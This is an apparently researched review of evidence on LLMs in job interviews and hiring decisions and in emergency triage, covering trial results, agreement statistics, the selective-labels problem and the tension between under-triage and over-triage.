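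Fine-tuning does not guarantee good probabilities either. LifeSentence generates a single future for each person instead of a range of possible ones. Liu and colleagues say it needs a way to express uncertainty before anyone applies it to individuals.

How much poor calibration matters depends on the use. An employer who interviews the ten highest-scoring applicants only needs them ranked correctly, and a model that overstates everyone's chances can still do that. A hospital that admits everyone whose risk is above 5% needs accurate probabilities. The hospital can correct an LLM's probabilities by comparing them with past patients' outcomes, but this requires the records that the LLM was supposed to make unnecessary.

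## Whether AI job interviews give employers better information

A CV does not show whether a claims handler can calm an angry customer or plans to move to another city, so no method of scoring CVs can account for either, but an interviewer can ask. In the Dutch birth competition, a regression that used only people's answers about their plans beat most of the survey entries. Employers have usually interviewed only a few finalists because recruiters' time is expensive, but an LLM connected to speech software can interview every applicant. The strongest reason to think that LLMs ease the problems of older tools is that they might collect better evidence instead of only scoring what is already on file.

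### What structure adds to an interview

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions in much the same order, and the interviewer rates the answers against a written guide. In an unstructured interview, the questions depend on how the conversation develops. Structure makes the answers comparable, keeps the interviewer off irrelevant subjects and removes some of the random variation that limits a score's validity.

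Personnel psychologists measure an interview's validity by how well its ratings correlate with later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. In a 1998 review that was the standard reference for many years, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimates to 0.42 and 0.19. They argued that earlier reviewers had overcorrected for the fact that employers have performance records only for people they hired. Structured interviews nevertheless ranked first among the methods they compared, ahead of tests of job knowledge (0.40) and cognitive ability (0.31).

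Even a correlation of 0.42 leaves a lot of room for error. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-rated of two random applicants will be the better worker about 64% of the time, compared with 56% for unstructured interviews and 50% for a coin flip.

These estimates come from interviews in which human interviewers both asked the questions and scored the answers. They are a good reason to try an LLM that sticks to a structured format, but they don't show that its interviews will be equally valid.

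### A trial with human recruiters making the decisions

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI interviews. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the rest choose.

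The AI interviewer converted the applicant's speech to text, used an LLM to write the next question and read it aloud. It followed the same guide as the human recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, such as work experience, career goals and willingness to work changing shifts. Both could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. For both AI and human interviews, a human recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

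| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 | |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) | +12% |
| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) | +17% |

Only 13% of PSG's own recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would raise retention, while 48% had predicted that they would lower it. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel again report a 12% increase in offers, more job starts and higher retention.

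Most applicants accepted the AI interviewer. Of those who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. They had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human. In the group assigned to the AI, 5% of interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it, and 7% failed for technical reasons.

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the extra offers to the AI collecting more of the information recruiters need. The AI covered at least ten topics in 50% of its interviews, compared with 25% for human recruiters. The median number of topics was nine for the AI and five for human recruiters. In human-led interviews, applicants were more likely to receive an offer when the interview covered more topics.

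But the decision may also affect the length of the interview. A recruiter who learns that an applicant lives too far away has little reason to ask about career goals. Human recruiters cut short about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant did not meet a requirement, whereas the AI did so in about 7%. Once Jabarian and Henkel accounted for test scores and other differences, the number of topics no longer clearly predicted offers in the human-led interviews. Some of the extra offers may therefore have gone to applicants a human would have turned away early, rightly or wrongly.

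The recruiters' behaviour also doesn't fit easily with the idea that AI interviews simply gave them better information. They gave AI-interviewed applicants fewer low scores and more medium ones, but not more high ones. When deciding on offers after an AI interview, they relied less on the interview score and more on the language test than they did after their own interviews. They knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so they may have trusted those interviews less or been more lenient towards applicants they had not met.

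### More hires or better-chosen hires

In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, a video interview from November 2026, Jabarian describes the higher retention as a sign of better matches between workers and jobs. But the 17% increase counts everyone who applied, so it rises automatically when more people are hired. Whether the AI interviews helped recruiters find people who stay depends on retention among those who started:

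- human interviewer: 626/763 = 82.0%
- AI interviewer: 2,172/2,653 = 81.9%

The relative increases also imply that the share of starters who stayed barely changed, since retention among all applicants rose 17% and starts rose 18% (1.17/1.18 is about 0.99). The Tinbergen Institute's *AI Automation of Job Interviews* (2025), a summary of a talk on the trial, reports a 16–18% increase in retention among all applicants over periods of up to four months, which is also close to the increase in starts. The trial therefore shows that PSG hired more people who were about as likely to stay, but it doesn't show that anyone got better at predicting who would stay.

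The AI group did better at one earlier step. Among people who accepted an offer, 73% of those interviewed by the AI started work, compared with 69% of those interviewed by a human. To start, they had to pass the client's checks and turn up for training, so the higher rate is some evidence of better selection, or perhaps of applicants who understood the job better.

Hiring more people without a drop in retention is also an achievement if interviews normally help to identify people who will leave. An employer who lowers its hiring standard without learning anything new about applicants should expect the additional hires to be worse than the rest. For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 99 more people starting work, of whom about 80 stayed for a month, which is about the same proportion as among the other starters. One explanation is that the AI interviews gave recruiters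 enough information to hire more people without hiring worse ones. Another is that both kinds of interview predict retention so poorly that lowering the standard doesn't affect it. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison is also too imprecise to show that retention among starters was the same. With 763 starters in the human group, the true difference could be about three percentage points in either direction. If only 60% of the additional starters had stayed, retention in the AI group would have fallen to about 79%, at the edge of that range.

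The evidence on productivity is even more limited. Zhao and Wei point out that only some of the hires had performance records, and that the three performance measures covered different sets of workers and months. Jabarian and Henkel found no statistically significant or economically meaningful differences. This makes a large fall in productivity among the recorded workers unlikely, but it isn't evidence of an improvement either.

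PSG had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post as its chief AI economist.

### Shortlists of a fixed size

PSG's recruiters could make as many offers as they liked, so it is hard to separate better selection from more hiring. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by fixing the number of people recruiters could shortlist. They ran two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work.

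Micro1's AI interviews each applicant for 30–40 minutes about the skills the job requires, with a short coding task for technical roles. It then rates the applicant on each skill as "not familiar", "junior", "mid-level" or "senior". Recruiters see these ratings in a report.

In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw only the CV and a keyword-based CV score, and recruiters who also saw the AI report. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiters had chosen them or what the AI report said. The manager passed 46% of the applicants chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (standard error 8.5). Since all the applicants had completed the AI interview, the report is the likely reason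 for the difference.

The other experiment tested the interview as part of a normal hiring process. Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior software job to a process with or without an AI interview, and recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. In the AI group 19 finalists passed, compared with 12 in the other group, a difference of 20.0 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8.

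Both results are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 1 to 34 points for the experiment with the report and from about −3 to 43 for the full process. Adjusting for applicants' characteristics raised the estimates to 28.7 and 26.2 points, but the samples are small, with 140 finalists in one experiment and 70 in the other. In the full process, recruiters also had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from in the AI group, which could account for 4.5 of the 20 points, according to one simulation.

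The report helped because keyword scores could not separate the best applicants and CVs were unreliable about skills. The finalists chosen from CVs had an average keyword score of 92, and the highest score anyone received was 96.5. In the full process, 21% of those who completed the interview listed at least one required skill in which the AI rated them "not familiar". An outside software developer checked 60 transcripts without seeing the AI's ratings and made 180 judgments about whether an applicant had shown a skill. The developer agreed with the AI in 96.1% of them and was stricter in the other seven.

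To see where the report helps most, Aka and colleagues used micro1's past records to predict who would pass the final interview. They trained one model on the CV score and basic facts about the applicant and the job, and a second on the same data plus the AI's skill ratings.

| Candidates | Number tested | AUC without AI ratings | AUC with AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 497 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
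| All others | 1,686 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The ratings added about twice as much for junior candidates, who have less work history to put on a CV. Because their experiments covered only junior technical jobs, Aka and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on the benefit to expect elsewhere. The AUC figures may also be slightly too high, because recruiters could have told some hiring managers what the AI had reported.

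### Applicants who do not finish

An interview gives no information about people who refuse to take it. Only 25% of the applicants whom micro1 invited to an AI interview completed one. Those who completed it had only slightly higher CV scores than those who dropped out, and education, experience, gender and CV score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

Applicants who completed the AI interview may have wanted a job more than those who didn't. Aka and colleagues looked up 3,641 applicants on LinkedIn five months later. Of those who had completed the interview but failed it, 21% listed a new job, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. Recruiters in the AI group mostly ignored the people who had dropped out, so some of the 20-point gain may reflect applicants' motivation rather than the contents of the report.

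Other employers may lose the applicants they most want. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested one-way interviews, in which applicants record answers without a live interviewer. According to Aka and colleagues' summary of the experiment, which involved roughly 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States, requiring an AI-scored interview cut the share who continued their application by about 53%. The effect was concentrated among women and the best-qualified applicants. An employer who checks only how well the interview ranks those who finish it would miss this loss.

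The interviews also shift work from employers to applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that micro1's recruiters saved about 78 hours while applicants spent 4,170, or roughly 53 applicant hours for each recruiter hour saved.

### What agreement with a hiring team measures

An applicant can pass a hiring manager's interview without being good at the job. The manager and the AI may both favor people who talk fluently about software, including some who write it badly. It is also unclear whether CV-screening models pick people who will do the job well, because researchers often test these models against employers' decisions.

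Sood, in *RecruitBench*, assembled 1,594 candidates for 18 jobs at start-ups. Professional recruiters had found these people and put them forward, and the start-ups had invited 31% of them to an interview. Sood tested how well GPT-5.2 could predict the invitations for 470 of the candidates:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best keyword method | 0.545 |
| GPT-5.2 with the CV and job description | 0.620 |
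| With examples of similar candidates whom the employer had accepted | 0.630 |
| With a profile of the hiring manager | 0.660 |
| With both | 0.685 |

With a test set of this size, the best AUC is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.05. Sood also pooled the jobs, whose invitation rates ranged from 12% to 53%, so a model could raise its AUC slightly by giving higher scores to everyone who applied to the less selective employers.

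Recruiters had already removed the obviously unsuitable people, which made the task hard, so the result understates how well the model would separate good candidates from bad among unscreened applicants. The model still did much better than keyword matching, which was close to guessing.

But the label records whether a hiring team wanted to meet someone. Sood calls the benchmark "outcome-grounded" and says it does not assume the teams' decisions were optimal or unbiased. The hiring manager's profile came from a conversation about what the manager wanted, and it improved the predictions more than the examples of accepted candidates did, as one would expect if part of the task is learning a particular manager's preferences. If the manager wrongly dismisses people from lesser-known universities, a model that copies the mistake will get a higher AUC than one that rates their ability correctly.

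Agreement with recruiters is useful to an employer who wants the same decisions at a lower cost. Improving those decisions requires information about how people perform after they are hired, which doesn't exist for most applicants because they are never hired.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Employers learn how well applicants do the job only if they hire them, so a score that predicts performance well can look useless. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because earlier decisions determine which applicants have a label, meaning a recorded outcome.

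Suppose an insurer scores 200 job applicants, half of them high and half low. Its recruiter hires 50 of the high scorers based on their scores alone, and ten low scorers who did unusually well in conversation.

| Score | Applicants | Would do well if hired | Hired | Hired and did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Low | 100 | 30 | 10 | 8 |

The score is informative, because high scorers are twice as likely to be good at the job. But the insurer sees only the last two columns, where 60% of the high scorers and 80% of the low scorers did well, so it might conclude that a low score predicts better performance. The hired low scorers look good because the recruiter picked them for a quality that the score missed. The insurer has no data on the 90 rejected low scorers, of whom only 22 would have done well.

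Counting rejected applicants as failures creates the opposite error. The success rates would then be 30% for high scorers and 8% for low scorers, which makes the score look almost twice as informative as it is.

This problem affects the AUC figures from micro1's past records. Everyone in that sample had reached the final interview, usually because a recruiter had seen a good AI report. The figures therefore measure how well the ratings distinguish among people already selected partly on those ratings. They could be higher or lower for all applicants.

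### Ways round the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to hire some people regardless of their scores. If the insurer gave jobs to 20 randomly chosen low scorers, it could expect about six to do well, which would reveal the true rate of 30%. Employers seldom agree to this because they expect the other 14 to do badly.

Differences between recruiters can provide similar evidence at no extra cost. Suppose two recruiters each receive 100 applicants at random. A strict recruiter hires 20, of whom 16 do well, and a lenient one hires 30, of whom 21 do well. If the lenient recruiter accepts everyone the strict one would, the ten additional hires include five who do well. The employer has then learned how some people the strict recruiter would reject perform. PSG assigns applicants to recruiters in rotation, which is the kind of assignment this method needs, but it is often doubtful that a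 lenient recruiter would accept everyone a strict one would.

Another approach is to randomise the selection procedure and measure an outcome that every applicant has. "Hired and still employed after a month" is true or false for everyone who applied, including those who were rejected. Jabarian and Henkel's comparison of all applicants is therefore sound, although a higher rate could reflect more hires, better hires or both. Aka and colleagues removed that ambiguity by fixing the number of places.

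Researchers can also track rejected applicants, as Aka and colleagues did on LinkedIn. This shows whether the applicants found work elsewhere, but not whether they would have done well in the job they didn't get.

### Selection without a human decision

In the PSG and micro1 experiments, people made every hiring decision. The results may not carry over to a system that also scores the interviews and chooses whom to hire, because human reviewers may notice things that the software misses.

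In a study led by Akshat Lakhiwal at the University of Georgia, hundreds of online job-seekers recorded one-way video interviews (Melancon, 2026, *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*). Those who knew that an AI would rate them exaggerated more than those who expected a human. The AI scored people who exaggerated as highly as those who honestly described the same qualifications, while human raters generally marked the exaggerators down. The additional exaggeration disappeared when the researchers told applicants what the AI would look for. The AI rated facial expressions, sentiment and keywords, so a current LLM that asks probing follow-up questions might do better, but that has to be tested.

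Research on more automated systems has mostly used artificial applicants. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) examines rules for when an automated interviewer should decline to make a recommendation, using synthetic answers for jobs in software, customer support and operations. One rule withheld unstable decisions, but ten of the eleven additional decisions it withheld had agreed with the provisional reference answers. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) lets one agent represent the candidate and another the employer. The experiment had no real candidates and no records of interviews, offers or job performance, so it cannot establish whether using two agents is more accurate than asking a model once.

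The largest gap in the evidence is long-run job performance under fully automated selection. PSG's records cover retention for up to four months and productivity for some hires, and Aka and colleagues have no data on retention or performance after hiring. To fill the gap, an employer would have to randomly assign applicants to AI or human selection, hire the same number from each group and track everyone's work for a year or more. The trial would need about 2,400 starters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one-month retention from 82% to 85%. That is three times as many people as PSG hired through human interviewers.

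## How well language models sort patients by urgency

Hospitals treat even the patients they rank as least urgent and record what happens to them, whereas employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done. Emergency triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care, should therefore be a good place to check scores against outcomes. Most studies of LLM triage have instead compared the model's answer with a nurse's, or with one that doctors agreed on in advance.

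### Five levels of urgency

Many hospitals in the United States and elsewhere use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. The triage nurse works through three questions:

1. Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the patient at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
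3. How many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, will the patient probably need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a level 3 patient up to level 2.

To answer the last question, the nurse predicts what the staff will do, which is only a proxy for urgency. If a hospital tends to order fewer tests for some group of patients, a nurse who predicts correctly will give those patients lower priority, much as the cost-predicting tool did with Black patients.

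Under-triage leaves an ill person waiting, and over-triage moves someone ahead of people who need care more. At Princess Margaret Hospital in Hong Kong, which uses a similar five-level scale, patients in the third category typically wait about 32 minutes and those in the lowest two about four hours (Wong and Wong, 2026, *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*).

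### Which answer counts as right

Suppose a man arrives with chest pain and a busy nurse puts him at level 3. Senior clinicians who later read the nurse's notes choose the more urgent level 2, because he could have been having a heart attack. Tests show indigestion, and he goes home. A model that answers "level 2" agrees with the senior clinicians, disagrees with the nurse, and looks too cautious given the test results.

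All three standards have faults. The nurse's label includes the nurse's mistakes. The panel has more time but sees the same limited notes. The patient's later course shows how ill he was, but it also reflects facts that nobody could have known when he arrived, and it can depend on how long he waited.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, tested the same methods against different kinds of label. They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, the usual statistic in this field:

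κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O_ij / Σ(i − j)²E_ij

O_ij is the number of patients placed at level i by the model and at level j by the reference. E_ij is the number expected by chance, given how often each uses each level. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one, and errors in either direction count equally.

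| Cases | Source of the label | Main model, plain prompt | Main model, step-by-step reasoning | o3-mini, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESI handbook | Textbook answers | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Korean hospital records | Three experts, in hindsight | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| American hospital records | The nurse on duty | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Asking the model to reason step by step did not change its agreement with the experts but greatly reduced its agreement with the nurses. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the experts more than the main model did, but agreed with the nurses much less. Lee and colleagues suspect that errors in the nurses' labels partly explain the difference. The sets also contain different patients, and the Korean records include a nurse's diagnosis, so the source of the labels can't explain all of it.

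The choice of statistic also matters. On the American records, a logistic regression trained on 10,000 earlier patients chose the same urgency level as the nurse about as often as the plain-prompted LLM did (56% and 57%), and its average squared error was about the same. But its kappa was only 0.31, compared with 0.56 for the LLM. Kappa is lower when a tool places patients close together on the scale, as the regression must have done. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss this weakness, which matters because triage is meant to tell patients apart.

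The LLM could sort patients without local records, but it did better when its prompt included 40 similar past cases from those records, with their labels. Kappa rose to 0.67 on the Korean records and 0.65 on the American ones.

### Agreement with nurses

The largest set of results by the nurses' standard comes from a German university hospital. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used all 16,107 visits by adults who walked in between October 2023 and February 2024. The models received the presenting complaint, vital signs and other triage notes for these visits, and assigned an ESI level to each.

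Kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that led the model through the triage procedure in steps came near the top of that range, and Benning and colleagues conclude that such prompting appears to matter more than the model's size or design. The models did badly at a second task, deciding whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or the urgent care practice, and none had a kappa above 0.30. When the researchers repeated the requests, answers varied substantially in 23% of cases.

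Most models were also overconfident. The average gap between their stated confidence and their agreement with the nurses ranged from 10 to 36 percentage points. Having nurses check only the low-confidence cases won't work if a model nearly always reports high confidence. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave "high" confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 cases in which they under-triaged an emergency.

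Agreement with nurses is a useful test of a model if the nurses are usually right. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, 2026) compared the decisions of nurses in Lille with the consensus of three senior emergency physicians and found an F1 of 0.30. A model that copied those nurses perfectly would get the same score. The physicians had disagreed on 24% of the patients before discussing them. The study covers fewer than 1% of the hospital's visits, because few nurses volunteered to record their interviews, so nurses in general may do better. Lansiaux's system, a small language model trained on the physicians' labels, had an F1 of 0.90, but its accuracy fell from 100% on the training data to about 50% on validation data, so the F1 is unreliable.

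### Judging the same patients in two ways

Wong and Wong's study in Hong Kong is more informative because it applies two standards to the same patients. They gave the triage notes from 236 visits in 2023 to two versions of a system built on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model. The plain version had the definitions of the five triage categories. The other version retrieved relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar cases from 3,000 visits to the same hospital in 2024. It made a provisional recommendation from each source, then reconciled the two.

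Retrieval raised exact agreement with senior triage nurses from 54% to 80% and kappa from 0.80 to 0.90. The nurses labelled the cases without seeing the original decision, and two of them had a kappa of 0.89 with each other.

Wong and Wong then looked up what had happened to 226 of the patients. Thirteen had a life-threatening course, 117 needed admission or substantial treatment, and 96 needed neither. The table combines the first two groups as "seriously ill".

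| | Nurses on duty | Plain model | Model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patients in the top three categories (of 130) | 117 | 122 | 124 |
| Seriously ill patients in the lowest two categories (of 130) | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Other patients in the top three categories (of 96) | 18 | 30 | 19 |

The plain model, which matched the expert label only about half the time, put fewer seriously ill patients in the slow queue than the nurses did. But it also moved 30 of the 96 less ill patients ahead, while the nurses moved 18. None of the three put any of the 13 most seriously ill patients in the lowest categories.

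Wong and Wong combined the two kinds of error into one score. They gave 5 error points for each life-threatening case placed in the lowest two categories, 2 for each other seriously ill patient placed there, and 1 for each less ill patient placed in the top three. The nurses got 44 points (13 × 2 + 18), or 19.5 per 100 patients. The plain model got 46 (8 × 2 + 30), or 20.3 per 100, and the model with retrieval got 31 (6 × 2 + 19), or 13.7 per 100.

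These weights reflect a judgment about how many cases of over-triage are as bad as one missed case. If a missed case counts for more than 2.4 points instead of 2, the plain model has a lower harm total than the nurses. At 5 points, the totals are 83 for the nurses, 70 for the plain model and 49 for the model with retrieval. The model with retrieval leads regardless of such choices, since it missed fewer than half as many seriously ill patients as the nurses and over-triaged only one more. But the numbers are small, and chance could easily produce the difference between its results and the nurses' (p = 0.29). Its harm score was lower than theirs for 14 patients and higher for eight.

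The comparison may also favour the models slightly. The nurses' decisions determined how long these patients waited, so some patients in the slow queue may have become seriously ill while waiting. Such a case counts as an error by the nurse, while a model that rated the patient as urgent is scored as correct, even though its rating had no effect on the patient's care. Wong and Wong had records from only one hospital, and they left out ten patients who went home before a doctor saw them.

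### The test of ChatGPT Health

An app on a phone has a harder task than a hospital system, because no nurse has examined the patient. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They used 60 cases written by clinicians, made up of 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians set the right answer on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

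Each case appeared in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This gave 960 answers. Half of the cases had a single right answer, with these results:

| Right answer | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
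| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% in the last row, which made headlines, is 33 errors in 64 answers. All 64 answers concern either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In many of these, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the explanation identified signs of danger but the advice was to wait, another case of reasons that don't match the decision.

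After the journal's reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these to the emergency department. Pooling both sets would give an under-triage rate of 17%, but that figure is no more meaningful than the original 52%, because each depends on which illnesses the researchers included. In the published reviews, one reviewer also pointed out that 16 versions of a case are not 16 separate tests if the changes hardly affect the answer.

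Playing down the symptoms had a strong effect in the borderline cases, where the physicians had accepted either of two neighbouring urgency levels. The recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when someone played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). A patient's relatives shouldn't be able to change the recommended urgency by dismissing the illness. Still, only 18 of the 480 borderline answers fell outside the accepted range, so at least 22 of the 40 shifts in total were between two acceptable answers. In the cases with one right answer, playing down the symptoms had no significant effect.

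Race and gender had no significant effect either, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a large one. The confidence interval for Black patients' odds of under-triage ran from half to more than seven times the odds for white patients.

Irrelevant details also affected a safeguard separate from the triage scale. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis-line notice to people at risk of suicide. In one scenario, the notice appeared in all 16 versions that left out laboratory results and vital signs, and in none of the 16 that included them.

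### What changes when the model can answer in sentences

OpenAI disputed the design of the test. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that people normally use the product in conversations where they can answer follow-up questions. The test's prompt required the model to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask for more information.

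In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) checked how much this mattered by running the original 60 cases through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They presented the cases in clinical wording or in a patient's words, and had the models answer with a letter or in free text. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted all the free-text answers, including their own, to letters.

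| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84% | 21% |

Letting the models answer in free text therefore did not correct their errors, although Fraile Navarro and colleagues had claimed it did in an earlier version of the paper. They had based that claim on their own scenarios, including an asthma case that Gemini 3.1 Pro got right in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 answers given as a letter. They now say the claim does not hold in general.

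The free-text "misses" on patient-worded emergencies were less alarming than the 50% figure suggests, because all recommended same-day care, which the scoring models had to record as "24–48 hours". A typical answer to the ketoacidosis case that gave no measurements told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. Of all free-text answers to patient-worded cases, 60% depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. The four-letter scale can't record such conditional advice, and because the test used only one message, it didn't show how the model would respond to the patient's reply.

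The newer models did better than ChatGPT Health on one case that it had clearly failed. In the original format, they recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient with measurements in all 12 runs, whereas ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16. For the asthma patient without measurements, they usually chose a lower level of urgency than the reference answer, whatever the format. The physician who audited the answers did not think an emergency visit was the only defensible advice for that patient, so some of these apparent errors may be due to a flawed reference answer.

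The experiment did not retest ChatGPT Health itself, which may behave differently from the models behind it. Because the models generated new answers for each format, the experiment also can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the scoring models recorded it. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a different test, in which ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, compared with eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

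### The price of caution

OpenEvidence, a product for doctors that retrieves medical literature before answering, made fewer dangerous errors on the same 960 prompts. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it rated 12.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, all of them cases without measurements. Playing down the symptoms had no detectable effect. OpenEvidence declined to choose an urgency level in 65 answers, all for less urgent cases described by symptoms alone.

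OpenEvidence over-triaged 68% of patients who could stay at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health's 65%. Suppose 1,000 people consult an app, of whom 20 have an emergency and 500 could stay at home. At ChatGPT Health's rates, the app would miss about ten emergencies and send 324 people to a doctor unnecessarily. At OpenEvidence's rates, it would miss two or three and send 340. OpenEvidence's result is clearly better for the patients, but both would put a heavy load on doctors. The real rates will differ, since a handful of written cases can't represent everyone who uses an app.

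Over-triage is common in other tests of advice to the public. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors were too cautious, and with an ordinary prompt they recognised only 13% of the cases that needed no doctor. A prompt based on how experienced people make quick decisions raised this to 30%, while correct answers on emergencies fell from 100% to 98%. The test had only two emergency cases, so it is a poor measure of the added danger. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* reports a Japanese test in which the model instead repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action for symptoms that called for it. Settings that made its answers more consistent did not correct this.

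The mix of cases in a test can hide either problem. Six models averaged 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the cases were emergencies. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% on that test but 2% among the app's 1,000 users.

### Diagnosis with questions and tests

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, can gather information that is missing from a one-message test. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests, weigh the cost of those tests and debate the diagnosis. In a study published in Science in October 2026, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system diagnosed 80% correctly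 and physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

Extra information helped the doctors too, since those without reference materials diagnosed only 22% of the difficult cases, the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they worked alone on cases that hospitals normally give to specialists or teams. According to Sizov's report for InternetUA (2026), much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the panel arrangement added to it.

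These results concern diagnosis, not triage. A triage nurse has to decide within minutes, before most tests are available, and may rank a patient correctly without knowing what is wrong. But the study gives reason to doubt that one-message tests show the limits of what LLMs can do in medicine, because a system no longer has to guess if it can ask whether an inhaler has helped or what a glucose meter shows. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

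### Missing evidence about patients

None of these triage studies reports whether patients recovered faster or died less often because an LLM had sorted them. The studies that use real patients apply models to old records, so the models' answers can't change anyone's care. For example, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several models on the records of 39,375 patients in Greece. In practice, nurses might ignore a correct warning or accept a wrong one, and seeing some patients sooner would mean seeing others later.

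A randomised trial could measure these effects, but it would have to be large. If 1% of emergency patients die within a week and better triage would reduce this to 0.8%, a trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Princess Margaret Hospital had 110,812 emergency visits in 2024, so a single busy hospital could recruit both groups in less than a year.

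## How applicants adapt to the system that scores them

Researchers who test a model on old records are scoring people who had no reason to adapt to it. Once an employer or hospital starts using a score, people learn what raises it and change whatever they can, so the score becomes less informative. This is Goodhart's law, one of the objections that Wang and colleagues raise against predictive tools.

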